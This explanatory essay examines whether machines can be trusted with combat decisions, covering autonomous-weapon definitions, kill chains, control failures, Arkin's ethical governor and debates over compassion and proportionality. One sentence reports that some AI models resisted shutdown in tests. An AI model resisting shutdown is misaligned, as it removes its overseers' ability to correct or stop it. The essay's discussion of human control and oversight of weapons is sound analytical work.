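# Whether machines can be trusted with decisions in combat, and how automated military systems have failed

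## What decisions do machines already make in war?

Armed forces use machines to find targets, to tell hostile objects from friendly or civilian ones and, in some cases, to attack without a person approving the shot. The practice is older than artificial intelligence (AI). A landmine explodes when a weight presses on it, without anyone choosing the victim, and warships have for decades carried radar-guided guns that can shoot down an incoming missile faster than a crew could react. AI has since made the practice much more common. The US Department of Defense alone has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to an October 2026 audit by Congress's watchdog, described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The auditors surveyed officials on ten of the projects, including tools that identify targets on the battlefield, process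 surveillance and help with tactical decisions.

Some people argue that a machine could follow the laws of war better than a frightened soldier does, because it feels no fear or anger and need not protect itself. These laws, known as international humanitarian law, require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and take feasible precautions. Others reply that a machine without emotion, loyalty or judgement will do things nobody can predict. Both sides talk about machines making "decisions", a word that covers several different jobs.

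### One attack, step by step

Military writers use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from finding a target to checking the damage. Suppose the crew of a missile-defence battery is guarding an air base.

The radar *detects* something moving sixty kilometres away. The crew or the software then has to *identify* it as an enemy missile, an airliner, or one of the base's own jets coming home. Speed, height and course help, as does identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The next step is to *decide* whether to attack. This is a separate decision because even a correctly identified enemy aircraft may be flying over a town. If the decision is to attack, the battery *fires* an interceptor and guides it to the target. Finally, somebody has to *assess* whether the interceptor hit, whether the crew needs a second shot, and what the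 debris fell on.

A machine can take over any of these steps and leave the others to people. Four kinds of system divide the work differently.

| System | Detect | Identify | Decide | Fire | Assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence battery in automatic mode | Machine | Machine, by preset rules | Machine, unless the crew stops it | Machine | Machine and crew |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Person, through the drone's camera | Person | Person | Person launches the attack, machine steers the last stretch | Person |
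| Autonomous drone | Machine | Machine, by matching a target profile | Machine, within an area a person chose | Machine | Usually people, with other sensors |
| Decision-support system | Machine | Machine proposes | Person, formally | Other weapons | Machine compiles, person reviews |

The battery does this much on its own because an incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond. Crews can usually also run it in a slower mode, in which they approve each launch.

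Terminal guidance has the narrower purpose of letting a drone finish its attack when jamming cuts the radio link to its pilot, which often happens near the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it). A person flew the drone, chose the target and gave up control only for the final dive, when the guidance could follow the target without a link. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones automate more of the flight. Outlook India reports that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, an operator selects the incoming drone and gives the order, and the interceptor can then guide itself to the target and attack it.

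The operator of an autonomous drone picks only the area and the type of target. The Israeli Harpy has worked this way since the early 1990s. It searches for enemy radar emissions and dives at their source, which needs no sophisticated AI because a working radar broadcasts its own position. Recognising a vehicle by its appearance is much harder. Ukrainian intelligence attributes something like that ability to the V2U, a Russian drone deployed in February 2025 that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without a radio link.

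Reports that weapons have chosen their own targets need some caution. A 2021 United Nations report led some analysts to conclude that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating forces autonomously in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes this. The claim that a Russian drone selected its own target at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 rests on evidence from Ukrainian officials, specialists and recovered wreckage, and Russia has not confirmed it. Investigators can recover a drone's computer and work out what it was capable of, but it is harder to establish whether a person chose the target in a particular attack.

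A decision-support system is software that gathers intelligence, proposes or ranks targets, or drafts plans, but does not fire weapons; a person formally decides. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in that war, can merge radar signals, imagery and communications into one picture, rank targets by importance, suggest which unit should strike and with what weapon, and then process damage reports to produce a new list. If an officer approves every proposal without examining it, the software is in practice making the decisions.

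The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, objects to saying that weapons decide anything. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) argues that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and that the same human must judge whether the attack is lawful and remains accountable for it. This seems right as a statement about legal duty, but in practice the person who launches a Harpy has decided to attack some radar in an area, and the weapon's sensors and software determine which one. A machine "decides" only in this limited sense, which does not imply that it has a mind.

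### Automated, autonomous, supervised

An *automated weapon* carries out fixed steps such as detecting, classifying and firing by preset rules, with or without a person approving each shot. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some weapons are both. A missile-defence battery is always automated, and it is also autonomous in automatic mode, when it fires without a person approving each shot. Autonomous weapons can also be simple, and the ICRC describes mines as an unsophisticated example.

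Two official definitions of autonomous weapons dominate the debate, and their wording is now nearly identical. The ICRC (2026) defines them as weapons that "once activated, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), generally known as Directive 3000.09, defines them as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version used the term "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human", but the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

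The ICRC and the Pentagon define autonomous weapons differently. The ICRC includes mines, which the Pentagon's directive excludes from its scope. The ICRC's definition also rests on what the user does not know. After activation, the weapon strikes when sensor readings match a general "target profile" (a shape, a heat signature, a speed), so the user cannot say in advance exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. The Pentagon's definition depends on who selected the target. If an operator chose it, the weapon is *semi-autonomous*, even if software tracks the target, times the shot and steers the munition.

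An operator may also choose a "specific target group", and there the border gets blurry. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies; a model of tank does not. Just Security poses the case of a drone swarm sent against one formation that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks nearby, has a person still selected them? The directive has no clear answer. (The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of it within 90 days.)

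The same aircraft can also fall into different categories depending on how its owners use it. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission under an operator who can step in. Yet in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on each target. A military could drop that last step without changing the hardware. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous one by what its users intend it to do, so a drone like the Altius arguably meets both definitions.

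Those two ways of running the Altius are commonly called *human in the loop* and *human on the loop*. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop an attack, but the weapon fires if the person does nothing. Just Security roughly matches the terms to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous and "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons.

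American policy on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* by Horowitz (2025), who formerly headed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy. Officials often talk as if it did. The policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander might exercise that judgement when launching a weapon and not again. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in the department's policy.

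The phrase has since appeared in military doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers an unpublished US targeting manual approved in April 2026. The manual describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. Asked about the manual, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

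Militaries now use autonomous weapons more narrowly than the technology would allow. According to the ICRC's 2025 paper, they generally target only military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians or with barriers to keep civilians out. Many of the weapons cannot move, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the major exception, and their harm to civilians led states to write special treaties. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as militaries invest in swarms, offensive loitering munitions, and weapons for a wider range of targets and settings.

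Supervision only helps if the supervisor uses the machine's output sensibly, and people sometimes trust it too much and sometimes too little. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output without good reason, so that people miss its errors or act on them. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's output without good reason, even when it is better than a person's judgement.

### Four kinds of control failure

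A *control failure* occurs when a system acts, or leads people to act, in a way that those responsible did not intend or could not stop in time. The term includes what the Pentagon calls an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. It also includes cases where an air-defense battery fails to intercept a missile because its software discarded the radar track, or where a planning tool draws a staff's attention to the wrong place without persuading them to do anything.

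The causes differ, and so do the remedies. Each of the examples here is invented.

- The machine misperceives. A battery's software classifies a friendly jet in a steep descent as a ballistic missile.
- The machine does what its users told it to do, which is not what they meant. A drone with orders to destroy every rocket launcher in a valley destroys one that its own side captured an hour ago and is towing home.
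- The machine's data are wrong. A targeting program lists a warehouse as an arms depot because nobody has updated the file since a bakery moved in.
- The person supervising the machine does not really supervise it. An officer with eighty proposals to clear in an hour approves each one after a glance at its colour code.

Better sensors might save the jet, but they would not help the bakery, because the software could recognise the building perfectly and still rely on an inaccurate record. The case of the towed launcher calls for better orders or software that can receive new information after launch. The officer needs more time or fewer proposals.

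Accidents tend to combine these causes. For instance, a misperception can do harm because the supervisor who should have caught it was not paying close attention. In war, an enemy also tries to cause these failures with jamming, decoys and false signals, so the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

### Deciding well and staying under control

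Whether machines can be trusted with decisions in combat depends on two questions. The first is whether a machine would decide well, hitting the right targets and avoiding the wrong ones at least as reliably as a soldier in the same position. The second is whether it would stay under control, doing what the people responsible intend and stopping when they tell it to.

Officials tend to ask for both performance and control. The June 2026 memorandum requires national-security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as quoted in Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The first two adjectives mostly concern performance, and the last two concern control. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, emphasized control. He could imagine AI determining what to hit, provided humans had confidence that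 it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

Whether a machine decides well and whether people can control it are separate tests, and a machine can pass one while failing the other. A sentry gun might fire only when switched on and stop the moment its operator releases a key, yet be unable to tell a farmer with a spade from a soldier with a rifle. A drone might tell combatants from civilians better than any infantryman, and so decide well by the standards it was launched with, but its operators could not recall it after a ceasefire if the radio link were down.

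The two demands can also conflict. A machine under complete control would carry out a massacre if its commander ordered one. A machine that refused would be making a better decision than the commander, but it would no longer be under the commander's control. So evidence that a machine meets one demand does not show that it meets the other. A low error rate in trials does not show that a crew could stop the weapon in time, and a weapon with a working off switch may still hit the wrong people.

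## Would a machine that need not protect itself hold its fire?

The best-known argument that machines could make better decisions in combat than soldiers comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He thinks robots could break the laws of war less often than people do, and that this would save civilian lives, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. According to Communications of the ACM, he proposed a project on armed robots and ethics to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received a three-year grant of $300,000. His team surveyed opinion, designed a control system and tested a prototype in simulation.

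The argument that Arkin makes in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* runs roughly as follows.

1. Soldiers abuse and kill civilians partly out of fear, anger and a wish for revenge.
2. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait when the identification of a target is uncertain.
3. A robot has no emotions to cloud its judgement, and it can avoid an error that psychologists call scenario fulfilment.
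4. Engineers can build the rules of war into it.
5. An army with such robots could therefore kill fewer civilians than one that relies on soldiers alone.

*Scenario fulfilment* is the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into what they already believe and to distort or ignore whatever contradicts it. Suppose a guard at a checkpoint expects a car bomb. If the next car speeds up, he thinks it is attacking; if it slows down, he thinks the driver is waiting for the right moment to attack. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

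Arkin also expects robots to carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, such as radar that works through walls, and to combine information from many sources faster than a person could. He adds that a robot in a squad could report abuses by the soldiers around it, and that its presence alone might deter such abuses. That may be true, but an unarmed robot with a camera could do the same.

### What American troops in Iraq reported

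Arkin's evidence that soldiers behave badly comes mostly from a survey by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team. In August and September 2006 the team gave anonymous questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. It also interviewed commanders and held focus groups, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. The resulting report was the team's fourth on the war and the first to cover battlefield ethics.

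About 10 percent of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants, meaning they had unnecessarily damaged property or hit or kicked someone. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Soldiers and marines differed quite a lot on some other questions.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
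|---|---|---|
| Noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. The same held for troops who had seen a lot of combat and for those who screened positive for a mental health problem. Troops who had lost a member of their team also committed more violations.

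These figures support the claim that anger and abuse go together, but they support the rest of Arkin's first premise less well. Anger may not cause the abuse, since troops who saw more fighting had both more reason to be angry and more opportunity to mistreat people. The definition of mistreatment groups a broken door with a beating and leaves out killing. The results Arkin quotes also don't cover fear, the emotion his argument about self-protection depends on.

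The survey also suggests a remedy that involves no robots, namely better ethics training, because nearly a third of the troops had faced situations that their training had not prepared them for. The Army later revised its training to give more attention to battlefield ethics, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. It is doubtful whether this helped. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) note in *Robots in War* that the Army's next published survey, in 2008, had similar results, although the new training had had little time to work by then.

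Arkin's own list of the causes of war crimes includes emotional ones that a robot would lack, such as revenge for heavy losses, frustration and pleasure in killing. But it also includes unclear orders, weak leadership and pressure to produce a high body count. Using a robot would remove none of these, and a commander under that pressure could set the robot to fire more readily.

### How certain must the shooter be?

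The premise that a machine need not protect itself is the most original part of the argument, and a simple calculation shows how much difference it can make. Suppose someone who may be an attacker or a civilian approaches a checkpoint. Let *p* be the probability that the person is an attacker, *C* the harm of killing a civilian, and *H* the harm that results from not firing at an attacker.

Firing does harm only if the person is a civilian, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Holding fire does harm only if the person is an attacker, so its expected harm is *p* × *H*. Firing is the less harmful choice when (1 − *p*) × *C* is smaller than *p* × *H*, which rearranges to

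*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose a soldier will die if he fails to shoot a real attacker, and his life and the civilian's count equally, so that *C* and *H* are both 1. The threshold is then 0.5, and he should fire whenever the person is more likely than not an attacker. If a robot with nobody behind it to protect takes his place, and the robot is valued at a tenth of a life, *H* falls to 0.1 and the threshold rises to 0.91.

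The difference matters most in doubtful cases. In a hundred encounters where *p* is 0.7, seventy of the people would be attackers and thirty would be civilians. A soldier following his threshold would fire every time, killing all thirty civilians. If robots followed theirs, they would never fire, and up to seventy of them would be destroyed. Counting each robot as a tenth of a life, that loss would be equivalent to at most 7 lives, compared with 30 if the soldier fired.

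In Arkin's design, a robot that is unsure of a target can also use the time it gains to manoeuvre for a better view, perhaps by driving right up to the person, which a sensible soldier would not do with a suspected bomber.

But all of this depends on *H* staying small. The table assumes that if nobody shoots an attacker, the attacker will certainly destroy the robot and kill anyone it is guarding.

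| Who or what is at risk | *H* | Fire when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| One soldier | 1 | 0.50 |
| A cheap robot | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| A robot that its owner values at half a life | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| A cheap robot and one soldier behind it | 1.1 | 0.48 |
| A cheap robot and five soldiers behind it | 5.1 | 0.16 |

If the robot has one soldier to protect, its advantage is gone. If it has five, then by this calculation it should fire at someone who is probably a civilian, as should a soldier in the same position. The calculation is no excuse under the laws of war, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Many autonomous weapons already in service, such as missile-defence batteries and the guns on warships, exist to protect people, so their *H* is high.

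An owner may also want to protect the robot because it is expensive, slow to replace or full of secrets the enemy wants. Arkin writes that armed robots do not need self-preservation "as a foremost drive, if at all", but leaving it out is a design choice. Designers could also program a robot to defend itself, and some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests without being instructed to.

A drone flown by a pilot on another continent already keeps the shooter out of danger, with a person making every decision. The self-protection argument therefore supports taking people off the battlefield, but it does not show that a machine should choose the targets. Arkin acknowledges that abuses have occurred with remotely piloted drones, and he worries that distance makes killing feel less real. If safe pilots still make bad decisions, danger to the shooter was only part of the problem, and the case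 for autonomy has to rest on the claims that machines would be free of anger and bias and would act faster.

A frightened guard may demand less certainty before firing and also overestimate *p*, seeing an attacker where the evidence points to a lost driver. Removing panic and scenario fulfilment would improve that estimate, but a robot's estimate comes from software, which can be wrong in its own way. Suppose the software assigns a probability of 0.95 to each person in a group, but only 40 percent of them are attackers. The robot will fire despite its strict threshold of 0.91, and 60 of every 100 people it shoots will be civilians. A calm soldier with an accurate estimate of 0.4 would not have fired.

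Software can reproduce scenario fulfilment if its designers let it keep a first classification after later readings contradict it. A machine without fear or anger also lacks the pity and reluctance to kill that sometimes stop soldiers from firing.

### The ethical governor

Arkin proposes building in the rules of war with a program he calls an *ethical governor*, after the device that keeps a steam engine within a safe speed. It sits between the robot's control software and its weapons. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) formally defines its purpose as ensuring that no response the robot carries out belongs to the set of unethical lethal responses. If the control software proposes such a response, the governor replaces it with an acceptable one or with no response.

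The governor runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military need exists and someone has assumed responsibility. It then works through these steps.

1. The control software proposes an attack. In the prototype it did so for every enemy it identified, so that all the restraint had to come from the governor.
2. The governor turns sensor readings, mission data and outside intelligence into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
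3. It checks whether the identification of the target is certain enough. If not, the robot may not fire.
4. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a military's orders on when its forces may shoot). A single violation blocks the attack. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot calls friendly forces to take a prisoner.
5. It looks for an obligation. At least one rule in force must actually require the attack, so the absence of a prohibition is not enough.
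6. It searches through the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination that is most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If every option does too much harm for the importance of the target, the robot does not fire.

Whenever the governor blocks an attack because of a prohibition, it tells the commander which rule was responsible.

In one simulated mission, loosely modelled on a real event, a drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside its kill zone. The control software proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because it had a rule against attacking near cultural landmarks, and the cemetery counted as one.

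The governor worked as its designers intended, but the simulation supplied the information that is hard to establish, namely that the mourners were enemy soldiers and the place was a cemetery. This particular check would not have stopped an attack on a funeral in an unmarked field.

In another of the team's simulations, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a position from which a bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack because a person, not the governor, had given the target a level of importance at which some civilian deaths were acceptable.

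The main limit on the premise that engineers can build in the rules is that some rules are hard to put into code. A ban on bombing hospitals translates fairly well if the map is accurate, but a ban on *excessive* civilian harm does not. Writing for UNODA (2017), the United Nations' disarmament office, Arkin himself listed reasons ethical rules are hard to program: they are abstract, their conditions are open to interpretation, the actions they call for may be just as vague, and they often conflict. Lin and colleagues add that software in general can run to millions of lines, written by teams, that no single person fully understands, and that its parts can interact in ways nobody has tested.

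Defenders of autonomous weapons have two replies. In *A Case for 'Killer Robots'*, Arandjelović argues that moral decisions are hard to codify largely because people make them inconsistently, so critics demand more of machines than of soldiers. The other reply, which he attributes to the philosopher Susanne Burri, is that a robot doesn't need sophisticated moral reasoning if a conscientious commander sends it only into situations where simple conditions are enough to justify an attack. I think Burri's reply is better, though it leaves much of the moral judgement with the commander.

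### Guilt as a running total

The governor acts before a shot, and a second component, the *ethical adaptor*, acts afterwards by imitating guilt. Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* explains the project by citing some researchers' view that good decisions require emotion, but it does not claim that the robot feels anything. "Guilt" here is a number that rises when an attack does more damage than the robot predicted or when people criticise its conduct. As the number grows, the robot loses the use of more of its weapons.

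After each attack the robot estimates the actual damage from its own sensors and from reports by people nearby. If the damage exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, the adaptor calculates

guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*).

Here *β* is the seriousness of what happened, *θ* is a threshold fixed before the mission, and *a* is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the mission becomes more important. The adaptor calculates *β* by adding a term for criticism from operators to a weighted sum of four quantities: friendly casualties, civilian casualties, civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed, and damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allowed.

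Arkin and colleagues work through an example in which an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit and expects no civilian harm. Troops on the ground then find two dead civilians, and the helicopter's sensors show a badly damaged building. With *a* at 0.75 and no deduction for the threshold, the sum is

0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75.

The 2 stands for the two deaths, and each 1 for harm one step above what was allowed. The team set the maximum at 100, so a second attack with the same result would bring the total to 115.5 and shut off every weapon. Before the total reaches the maximum, the adaptor disables weapons class by class, starting with the most destructive. The total never falls during a mission, but an operator can override the restriction by explicitly taking responsibility. A robot without usable weapons can still do reconnaissance.

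The team chose the weights arbitrarily to show that the mechanism works, not to propose values, but the structure still matters. Friendly casualties have an infinite weight, so a single one would disable the robot, whereas two civilian deaths within the permitted number would add only 1.5 points. *a* is also smaller for important missions, so the same civilian deaths restrict the robot less when its commanders want the target more. With *a* at 0.25, the helicopter's total would be 19.25.

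The adaptor works more like a circuit breaker than a conscience, and that may be its main merit, because it limits how long a malfunctioning robot can go on killing even if nobody has worked out what is wrong. But it takes effect only after people have died and somebody has counted them. If the bodies are under rubble and no troops are nearby, the count may not rise.

### Telling fighters from civilians

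This whole design depends on identifying the target correctly. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, has argued since the late 2000s that sensors may be able to tell a person from a car but not a fighter from a civilian, especially in wars where fighters wear no uniform. The law gives programmers little help, because it defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants and gives no description that a machine could match against an image.

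Arkin largely accepts the point about existing technology. He and his colleagues wrote that sufficiently accurate identification was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", and that their research assumed it would become possible. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin also calls it a profound challenge to recognize people who are out of the fight because they are wounded or have surrendered. But he sees no fundamental scientific barrier, and he points out that people once doubted supersonic aircraft and self-driving cars too. In his 2017 paper for the UN, he estimated that battlefield use was a decade or two away.

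Image recognition has improved greatly since Sharkey first raised the objection, so his older remarks about what sensors can do are partly out of date. His point about meaning has held up better. Even a machine that detects a rifle perfectly cannot tell from the rifle alone whether its owner is a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his goats. The machine also has to interpret the person's behaviour, which often requires knowledge of local customs that a more accurate picture does not provide.

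In a 2012 reply to Arkin, the philosopher Ryan Tonkens agrees that armed robots should follow ethical rules if armies build them at all, but he does not think that behaving better than soldiers would be enough to justify building them. The strength of his objection depends on the alternative to the robot. Fewer dead civilians is a very good reason to prefer the robot to a soldier with the same weapon in the same place, but the comparison with the troops of 2006 proves much less if the alternative is a better-trained soldier or no attack at all.

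### Where Arkin would use such robots

Robert Sparrow, another philosopher and a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, concedes that the case for them is stronger in restricted domains such as undersea or air combat, where there are fewer civilians and targets are easier to recognise. His best-known objection is that nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths such weapons cause. Arkin replies that a robot is not a moral agent and that a human must always bear the responsibility, as with any other weapon.

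Arkin (2015) also wants to limit the robots to specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. He would use them in high-intensity wars between states, not in counterinsurgencies, so that they rarely meet civilians. He would also send them alongside soldiers and give people the means to override them.

These limits make the proposal safer but weaken the argument for it. The survey that shows how badly troops behave comes from a counterinsurgency, where soldiers live among civilians and cannot tell who the enemy is, and Arkin would keep his robots out of such wars. Using them alongside soldiers is also a problem. A robot that enters a room alone can wait and look, but one protecting a squad from a sniper cannot, because a soldier may die if it hesitates. So a robot that can be sacrificed helps civilians most when it works ahead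 of the troops or without them.

Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres go much further than Arkin and argue that sufficiently advanced autonomous weapons could become the only ethical means of waging war. Arkin himself supported a call in 2013 by the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions for a moratorium, so that the weapons would have to meet international standards before any army considered deploying them, and he repeated his support in 2015. He does not oppose a ban in principle, but he considers one premature while research might still show that the weapons protect civilians, and he doubts that anyone could enforce it.

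In *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, a guest post for IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that even a moratorium was hard to imagine unless the weapons clearly violated the laws of war. As he noted elsewhere, armed forces already had Patriot missile batteries and Phalanx guns that could fire by themselves, and neither had an ethical governor.

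## Does judgement in war depend on emotion?

Arkin counts a robot's lack of emotion as an advantage, because fear and anger lead soldiers to kill people they should have spared. Critics answer that compassion and reluctance to kill also restrain soldiers. They often conflate this claim with two others: that nobody can judge a complicated situation well without emotion, and that a machine without feelings wrongs the people it kills, even if it kills only lawful targets.

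These claims need different kinds of support. Historical evidence could show whether compassion saves lives, and psychological research could show whether people without emotion make bad decisions. Good results could not refute the claim about wrongful killing, because it is meant to hold even when the results are good.

### Compassion as a brake

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, has argued from the beginning that emotion restrains violence. When it launched its report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch (2012) said such weapons would lack human qualities that check the killing of civilians. In a later report quoted by Common Dreams, the organisation described compassion as an emotion that "can generate restraint to violence".

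The argument has three premises: some soldiers hold their fire out of compassion when neither orders nor fear of punishment would stop them, a machine has no compassion, and nothing else in the machine would stop it from firing in those cases.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer collected the best-known examples of such restraint, stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not want to shoot. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, spared a man who was running along a trench while holding up his trousers. The Italian officer Emilio Lussu watched an Austrian light a cigarette and found he could not kill him. He offered the shot to his corporal, who also refused. Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath, disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, and handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot him.

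Walzer called these men "naked soldiers" and accepted that all of them were lawful targets. A machine that obeyed the laws of war perfectly could therefore have killed them all. But Graves's compassion did not save the German, and a few stories from memoirs cannot show how common such restraint is.

In *Men Against Fire* (1947), the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall claimed that only 15 to 25 percent of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired at the enemy in a typical battle, partly because their upbringing had taught them not to kill. If he was right, reluctance to kill was one of the strongest restraints in modern war.

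Historians have good reason to doubt Marshall. He said that his figure came from group interviews with hundreds of infantry companies. When the historian Roger Spiller examined the evidence in 1988, he found no sign in the surviving notebooks that Marshall had calculated such a ratio, and an officer who had accompanied Marshall did not remember him asking who had fired. Robert Engen, who later studied questionnaires completed by Canadian infantry officers during the war, also found little support for the claim. A soldier may also fail to fire for reasons other than compassion, such as being pinned down or seeing no one to shoot at.

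Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur whose call for a moratorium Arkin supported, made a more careful case in his 2013 report. He accepted Arkin's point about fear and anger, and added that robots do not rape and would not torture anyone unless programmed to. He worried that armies would build robots to meet the minimum standard expected of soldiers, and so lose soldiers' capacity to exceed it.

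Heyns also considered how emotion restrains governments. People are reluctant to go to war because they fear dying, losing relatives and having to kill, and robots would weaken these fears on the side that owns them. Each war could then kill fewer people, but wars could become frequent enough that total deaths rise. For example, if robots cut the deaths per war by 30 percent but made wars 50 percent more frequent, total deaths would rise by 5 percent. Remotely piloted drones and high-altitude bombing raise the same problem, so it is not specific to machines that choose targets.

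The best objection to the compassion argument is that engineers can program a machine to spare people. Heyns himself describes a robot that approaches an unidentified person and fires only if the person fires first. An army could add a rule against shooting enemies who are undressed or unaware of the robot. The robot would still follow that rule after an ambush, when a soldier who has lost a friend may no longer feel compassion.

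One reply is that a rule covers only the situations its designers thought of, and they are unlikely to list a man holding up his trousers. Another is that an army has little military reason to adopt a rule protecting lawful targets, and it could remove the rule with a software update. Armies can also train soldiers to kill more readily, but that takes longer and works less uniformly.

These replies show that autonomous weapons would remove a real safeguard, but not that more people would die overall. Nobody has measured whether compassion saves more lives in war than fear and anger take.

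### A fighter who may be surrendering

The laws of war require judgements about other people's intentions, though they do not require soldiers to feel compassion. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects fighters who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are unconscious or too badly wounded to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they do something hostile or try to escape.

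Suppose a ground robot is watching the door of a farmhouse after a firefight. A man comes out with his left hand raised and his right arm hanging at his side. He has a rifle slung across his chest and walks towards the robot, shouting. He may be surrendering with a broken arm, or he may be trying to get close enough to attack.

A programmer could try several simple rules.

| Rule | Whom it could wrongly kill | Whom it could wrongly spare |
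|---|---|---|
| Spare anyone with both hands raised | A man with a broken arm | An attacker with a grenade in his fist |
| Spare anyone who has put down his weapon | A man who cannot unfasten his rifle | An attacker with explosives under his coat |
| Spare anyone who shows a white flag | A man with nothing white to wave | An attacker who uses the flag as a trick |
| Spare anyone who has not fired first | Nobody who is surrendering peacefully | An attacker who is waiting to get closer |

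Robert Sparrow, whose objection about responsibility came up earlier, considers another solution in *Robots and Respect*. Fighters could carry a "surrender beacon", a device that signals they have stopped fighting. But a badly wounded soldier may have had no chance to switch it on, and to a robot he may look like someone lying in ambush. Sparrow points out that people can often recognise such cases from the context and their expectations about how others behave. At the farmhouse, a soldier might reason that an attacker would have stayed behind the wall, or that the man's friends are dead and he has no reason to keep fighting.

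The rule against firing first works well here if the army can accept losing the robot and the robot has nobody to protect. The rule is less useful for a loitering munition, which can't take prisoners and may have no time to wait as it dives at a trench. Artillery shells can't take prisoners either, so many existing weapons share this limit.

*Proportionality* prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Besides counting the civilians at risk, the attacker must judge how much the target matters, whether another weapon or another way of achieving the same goal would do less harm, and what would happen if the attack were delayed.

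Suppose bombing a bridge would probably kill three civilians. At noon an enemy armoured column is about to cross it and surround a town, so the attack may be proportionate. By four o'clock the column has turned back, and the same three deaths would probably be excessive. The bridge and the people on it would look the same in a drone's footage at both times.

There is no formula for deciding how many deaths are justified to delay a column. Heyns notes that lawyers interpret the proportionality rule using ideas such as "common sense", "good faith" and what a reasonable military commander would do. He also reports a proposal to let commanders make the proportionality judgement, at least initially, and leave other parts of an attack to the machine. This could work if little changes between launch and attack, but the drone sent to the bridge at noon would need new orders by four o'clock.

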